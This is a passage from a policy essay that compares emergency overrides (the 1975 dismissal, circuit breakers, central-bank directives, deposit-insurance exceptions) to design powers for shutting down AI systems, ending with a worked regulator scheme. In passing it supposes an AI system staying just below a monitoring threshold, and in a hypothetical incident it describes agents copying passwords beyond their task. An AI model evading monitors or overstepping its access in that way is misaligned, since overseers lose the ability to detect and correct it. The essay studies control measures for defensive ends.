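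Deciding what the rule should be is difficult. If the constitution required a governor-general to dismiss any prime minister who went thirty days without a budget, an opposition that controlled the Senate could force an election whenever it liked by blocking the budget for thirty days. If it protected any prime minister with a lower-house majority from dismissal, a government could try to carry on without lawful money. Either rule would settle the dispute between the two houses that Australians have argued about since 1975.

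Australia's 1999 republic proposal would not have codified the reserve powers. The president would have exercised them under the existing conventions, which courts still could not have enforced. Voters rejected the proposal, mainly because they disagreed about how to choose the president. A sensible compromise would be to write down only the cases nearly everyone accepts, such as dismissing a prime minister who loses an election and won't leave. That would make the power safer to use in those cases, but leave a repeat of the 1975 dismissal as uncertain as before.

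German chancellors have used a clear rule for an unintended purpose. A chancellor who loses a vote of confidence may ask the president for an early election. Helmut Kohl in 1982 and Gerhard Schröder in 2005 wanted an election, so they arranged to lose the vote by having their own supporters abstain. The Constitutional Court allowed both elections.

With AI, criteria can also go out of date within months. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it overstates how outdated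 the threshold was, but the threshold would clearly have missed an important model.

Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define which models a law covers and update that definition as the technology changes. They also favour if-then rules, which impose a duty only once a stated condition is met. A regulator that can redefine its own jurisdiction is harder to evade but also harder to restrain, and Winter and Bullock accept that elected bodies would need to supervise it.

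### Automatic triggers

With an automatic trigger, no one needs the courage to invoke a rarely used power. American stock exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. Under current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, the market closes for the day.

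Trading had halted under these arrangements only once before 2020, in October 1997, when the thresholds were different. During the panic over Covid-19, the 7 percent trigger stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. The mechanism worked each time, after more than 22 years without use. It is less clear whether the halts calmed investors. On 16 March the index fell 7 percent as trading opened and finished the day down 12 percent, though it did not reach the second threshold on any of the four days.

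China's experience with trading halts was much worse. On 4 January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5 percent fall and closure for the day at 7 percent. Both took effect that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the next halt stopped them, which brought the halt on sooner. The regulator suspended the scheme on 8 January. The two thresholds were probably too close together for ordinary price swings in China.

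Automatic triggers keep a power politically usable because nobody has to justify a personal decision to act, but they depend on a reliable measurement. Stock exchanges have a share index that everyone can see. No equivalent number shows whether an AI system is out of control, and a capable system that had access to the threshold might stay just below it. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for explaining an alert is a sensible compromise, because engineers still judge the evidence but can't put off acting.

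Perez discusses a stronger version, in which AI processors would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Nobody would then need to order a shutdown, but somebody would still have to decide whether to renew, and would need good evidence to refuse.

### Orders and powers that expire

An expiry date forces someone to decide at regular intervals whether to keep using a power. Each declaration under Canada's notwithstanding clause, for example, lasts at most five years. But the decision can become a formality. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The law also requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades Congress almost never did.

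Canada has had better results with its inflation target. Kronick, Ambler and Koeppl (2025), in *Don't Take It for Granted*, explain that the government and the Bank of Canada have renewed their agreement on a 2 percent target every five years since 1995. Before each renewal the bank studies the alternatives, and it has repeatedly found no good reason to change. Regular renewal keeps both sides familiar with the reasons for the target, but it also gives politicians a chance to add to the agreement. In 2021 a much longer statement, with new passages about employment, replaced the usual short one.

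Perez proposes that every emergency order on AI include its reasons and expire after a short period unless the regulator shows again that it is necessary. The order should also specify what the company must do to resume and who may certify that it has done so. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no such terms.

If the regulator misses a deadline, an expired shutdown order may let a dangerous system restart, while an expired permit may force a harmless one to stop. Short-lived shutdown orders therefore suit systems that hospitals depend on, and renewable permits suit a system that could do enormous harm and that few people yet rely on.

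### Overruling a central bank

Most rich countries leave interest rates to a central bank, because governments are tempted to keep rates too low before elections. Kronick and colleagues reproduce data from 18 countries between 1970 and 1999, in which inflation tended to be lower and steadier where central banks were more independent. Australia, Canada and Britain nevertheless let ministers overrule the bank. These powers are the closest existing parallel to a standing right to overrule a more expert agent, and no government has used them in their present form.

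| | Australia | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governor-general, on ministers' advice | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor |
| When | The treasurer and the bank's board can't agree | Consultation with the bank's governor has failed | Extreme economic circumstances, if the public interest requires it |
| What parliament receives | The order and a statement from each side | The directive and the government's reasons | The order |
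| When it expires | No fixed limit | After a period stated in the directive | After 28 days unless both houses approve, and after three months in any case |

#### The Coyne affair

Canada adopted its power after a crisis in which ministers had no orderly way to change the Bank of Canada's policy. James Coyne, the bank's governor, criticised the government in speeches, and ministers thought his interest rates were too high. They could not simply dismiss him, because he held office during good behaviour. In 1961 John Diefenbaker's government introduced a bill to declare his job vacant. The House of Commons passed it, but the Senate, where the opposition had a majority, rejected it. Coyne resigned anyway.

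In *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, Siklos (2010) reconstructed the economic data that officials had at the time and judged the case against Coyne "not proven", though policy had been too tight for a short period. The government had tried to remove Coyne, although its real complaint was about a decision. Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job only on condition that the law make clear who was ultimately responsible for monetary policy.

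Parliament added the power of direction in 1967. The minister must publish any directive, and people understood from the start that the governor would resign on receiving one. A minister who used the power would therefore have to defend it in Parliament and to financial markets while looking for a new governor. By design, the override is legally simple but would do the government serious political damage. Kronick and colleagues still worry that a government could abuse it, and they want Parliament to oversee its use more closely.

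#### Australia nearly gives up its power

Under section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959*, the treasurer and the bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board writes a statement of its position. The treasurer may then recommend a policy to the governor-general, who makes an order on ministers' advice. The treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy, and the board must carry it out. Parliament receives the order and both sides' statements within 15 sitting days.

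An independent review recommended repealing the power of Australian ministers to overrule the central bank, and in November 2023 the government introduced a bill to do so. The Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* records the reasons that Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, gave a Senate committee: nobody had ever used the power, similar countries had nothing like it, and it belonged to ministers rather than to parliament, which could still overrule the bank by passing a law. A Treasury official listed Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union as places without such a power. The list did not include Canada or Britain, whose systems of government are much closer to Australia's.

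Two former governors of the bank wanted to keep the power that ministers could have used against them. Ian Macfarlane thought it would be valuable "once or twice a century" (Johnston, *Former governors want power to overrule RBA to stay*). He told the committee that without it, a government in a crisis would rush through badly drafted legislation. Bernie Fraser predicted that politicians would sooner or later find other ways to limit the bank's independence. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, expected that ministers with no public procedure for overruling the bank would put private pressure on board members.

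The economist Steven Hamilton pointed to the Depression. In the early 1930s the treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to increase spending, but the chairman of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money, and the government had no way to overrule him. This is the best argument for the power because it is an actual case in which not having it mattered.

The Australian Greens also wanted to keep the power, but as protection for renters and people with mortgages against unreasonable rate rises. They had earlier pressed the government to use it to force a rate cut, whereas the former governors valued it as a power that ministers would almost never use.

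Parliament kept the override. The bill passed the Senate with Greens amendments on 28 November 2024 and became law the next day, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023* (2023). The final Act repealed only the first subsection of section 11, which was about keeping the government informed, and replaced it with a fuller version elsewhere. AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* reports that in talks with the opposition, the government had already offered to keep the override, but it did not agree to force a rate cut.

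The treasurer nearly lost this power because reformers took its disuse as a sign that it was unnecessary. Parliament considered repealing section 11 and decided not to, which probably left the power stronger, since it is now difficult to argue that a convention has made it obsolete. A legislature can therefore reinforce a dormant power by deciding to keep it, even if no one uses it.

Two features of the Australian procedure would work well for AI. The expert body puts its objections in writing, so the public can later judge who was right, and the government accepts responsibility for what follows. The timing would have to change, because the two sides can exchange statements before settling a disagreement about interest rates, but a rogue agent may need to be stopped immediately. An AI regulator would have to act first and publish both sides' accounts afterwards. It would also need people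 who can judge the evidence. A treasurer has a department of economists, while most governments have few people who could challenge an AI company's account of its own model.

### Protecting the person who decides

Kerr gave Whitlam no warning because he feared that Whitlam would have him removed first. An official whose job is secure can warn without that risk, so the party subject to the power has a chance to back down. Coyne (1961), defending his own position, argued more generally that officials such as the auditor general hold office during good behaviour so that only Parliament can remove them and they can keep watch over ministers. Such protection has limits, since it got Coyne a hearing in the Senate but did not keep him in office.

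Secure tenure also makes a bad holder hard to remove. Australia's 1999 republic proposal, by contrast, would have let the prime minister dismiss the president at once with a signed letter. A president in Kerr's position would have had even more reason to act without warning. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness, because the president could dismiss a homeland security secretary who wanted to shut down a model that the White House favoured.

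When several bodies must agree to use a reserve power, they share the blame for using it. When an American bank fails, the deposit insurer must normally choose the cheapest way to deal with it. It may set that rule aside to prevent a wider crisis, but only if two-thirds of its own board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it and the Treasury secretary agrees after consulting the president. Congress's auditors must then review the decision. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and by Sunday evening both boards and the Treasury secretary had agreed to protect every depositor there and at a second bank. The auditors published a first report in late April.

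Requiring this many signatures need not cause much delay if the people involved already know the procedure and have each other's telephone numbers. They had also used this exception during the 2008 financial crisis. A group that had never met might well have taken longer, and any one of the three could have blocked the decision. If an AI system is doing damage by the minute, it would be better to let one official alone issue an order that expires after a few hours unless others agree to extend it.

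### Keeping a fallback

A fallback reduces the harm of stopping a system, even if it replaces only part of the service. Airliners now navigate mainly by satellite, and the US Federal Aviation Administration is closing many of its old radio beacons. But it plans to keep almost 600, enough for an aircraft that loses its satellite signal to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. The government pays to maintain these beacons even though most pilots seldom need them. In October 2022, something disrupted satellite navigation around Dallas for nearly two days. Controllers rerouted some flights, pilots used older equipment, and there were no accidents.

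Perez proposes much the same for AI. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep only a minimum level of essential services running while an AI system was off, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. Rules for each sector would set that minimum. The regulator would need its own plan for working without the systems it might order stopped. Machines controlled by AI agents would have a manual stop that anyone nearby could use.

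Perez also wants a delay before some of an agent's actions become final. A bank might hold a large transfer for an hour, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable. This would help because a stop button can't reverse a completed payment. Delays would slow many services, so Perez would limit them to actions that could do serious harm.

Regulators also need expertise in reserve. Winter and Bullock argue that a government must start hiring before a dangerous system appears, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to test models take years. They suggest a reserve corps of industry specialists whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also suggest that companies report regularly, so that officials already know how to handle the information. An official who has read a company's test results every few months will understand an alarming result much faster.

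They also say that governments should spend almost any amount on such preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money. The same reasoning would justify nearly any AI programme, so it doesn't help governments choose between them. Their narrower claim, that capacity takes longer to build than a crisis takes to develop, is convincing and is enough to justify starting early.

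### Does an easier override invite abuse?

Most of these measures make an override easier to use, and a government may then use it for bad reasons. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators given hammers may "hallucinate nails". They reply that elected bodies can supervise regulators, and that they mostly propose information and staff, which are hard to use against anyone.

That is a fair defence of their own proposals, but not of a shutdown right. They deliberately did not recommend wider emergency powers because they worry that a government would use its control of AI to entrench itself. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Punishing a company by cutting it out of defence supply chains looks like an abuse when it has merely refused a contract term, but the government might need that same power in a real emergency.

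Review and narrow scope can help because they deter bad uses of a power more than good ones. Suppose that using an override does its holder 40 units of harm, mainly by disrupting services. A holder who values preventing a danger at 30 will not use it, and neither will a corrupt holder who would gain 30 from harming a rival. Now suppose that drills and fallbacks cut the harm to 10, and that a review board imposes a penalty of 50 on any order it finds unjustified. If the board judges both orders correctly, the first holder will act, because the benefit of 30 exceeds the harm of 10, but the corrupt holder will not, because the harm and the penalty total 60.

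| | Chance that the board penalises the order | Total expected cost | Gain from acting | Does the holder act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified order | 10% | 15 | 30 | Yes |
| Abusive order, strong review | 60% | 40 | 30 | No |
| Abusive order, weak review | 20% | 20 | 30 | Yes |

The reply to the objection therefore works only if reviewers can tell good orders from bad ones and are willing to say so. Courts often defer to governments on national security, and a company may settle rather than wait for a ruling, as Anthropic did in June. A narrow new power also doesn't restrain officials who can use a broader old one instead. If Congress passed a shutdown law full of safeguards but left export controls as they are, an official could avoid the safeguards by sending another letter. To prevent this, Congress would have to specify in the law that it was the only way to order a shutdown.

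Refusing to create a power to stop AI models does not remove the danger of abuse. In June, the American government had no law for stopping a model, but it stopped two anyway under an unpublished order with no end date. A power designed for this purpose, with proper review, would probably have been safer for Anthropic, even if officials had found it easier to use.

### A worked design

Suppose a country wants its AI regulator to be able to stop an agent service that one company runs for hospitals and banks. The hospitals use it to read scans and the banks use it to process payments. The regulator's director has a single seven-year term, and only the legislature can remove her. The law gives her three kinds of order:

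| Order | Who can give it | Grounds | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off an account or a capability | The duty officer | Credible evidence of serious harm within days | 24 hours |
| Return to an earlier version | The director | The same, if a smaller step has failed or clearly would | 7 days |
| Stop the whole service | The director and one of two independent commissioners | Imminent danger to life or essential services | 72 hours |

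The first order lasts only a day because a duty officer can give it alone. An order for a full stop expires sooner than an order to return to an earlier version because a mistaken stop does more damage. A judge must approve any renewal, based on new evidence. The grounds contain no exemption for tests that affect outsiders. If the company doesn't answer a serious alert within 30 minutes, the duty officer must cut off the account involved unless she explains in writing why not.

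The regulator sends an authenticated test order every month, on a date it chooses, and the company must cut off a dummy account and restore it. Twice a year the company goes back to the earlier version for an hour. Every hospital and bank also works one full day a year without the service, and only a few do so at a time, so that a failed drill never affects the whole country. The regulator reports the results to a legislative committee and withholds only details that would help an attacker.

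After cutting its staff, the hospital in the earlier example could read only 40 of its 100 daily scans without AI, so a full stop caused 65 units of harm and was justified only if there were more than 13 misread scans a day. Suppose the new rules require enough staff to read 60. A full stop would then cause 45 units of harm, and more than nine misread scans a day would justify it. If the earlier version of the AI can safely read another 30, going back to it would leave only ten scans unread and cause 15 units of harm, so more than three misread scans a day would justify that. The hospital has to pay for enough staff to read 20 more scans a day than it normally needs.

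At two o'clock one night, monitoring shows that agents at a bank are copying passwords they have no reason to use. The company doesn't reply, and at half past two the duty officer cuts off the bank's account. By six the same behaviour has appeared at two hospitals, so the director orders a return to the agents' earlier version, and hospital staff who practised this in the spring start reading the most urgent scans themselves. The company objects that the agents were only repairing a login fault. It must obey until its case is decided, but a judge hears the case within two days, and the regulator publishes both sides' statements within fifteen days. If the company is right, the law protects the duty officer from punishment for an honest mistake and compensates the hospitals for their extra costs.

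The design depends most on the monitoring, which the company runs. If the alert had never reached the regulator, the agents would have carried on until a customer noticed. The law could require a direct feed to the regulator and let hospitals and banks raise an alarm themselves, but someone at the regulator would have to understand the information by half past two in the morning. The design would also do little about a model whose weights anyone can download, because there would be no single company to receive the order.
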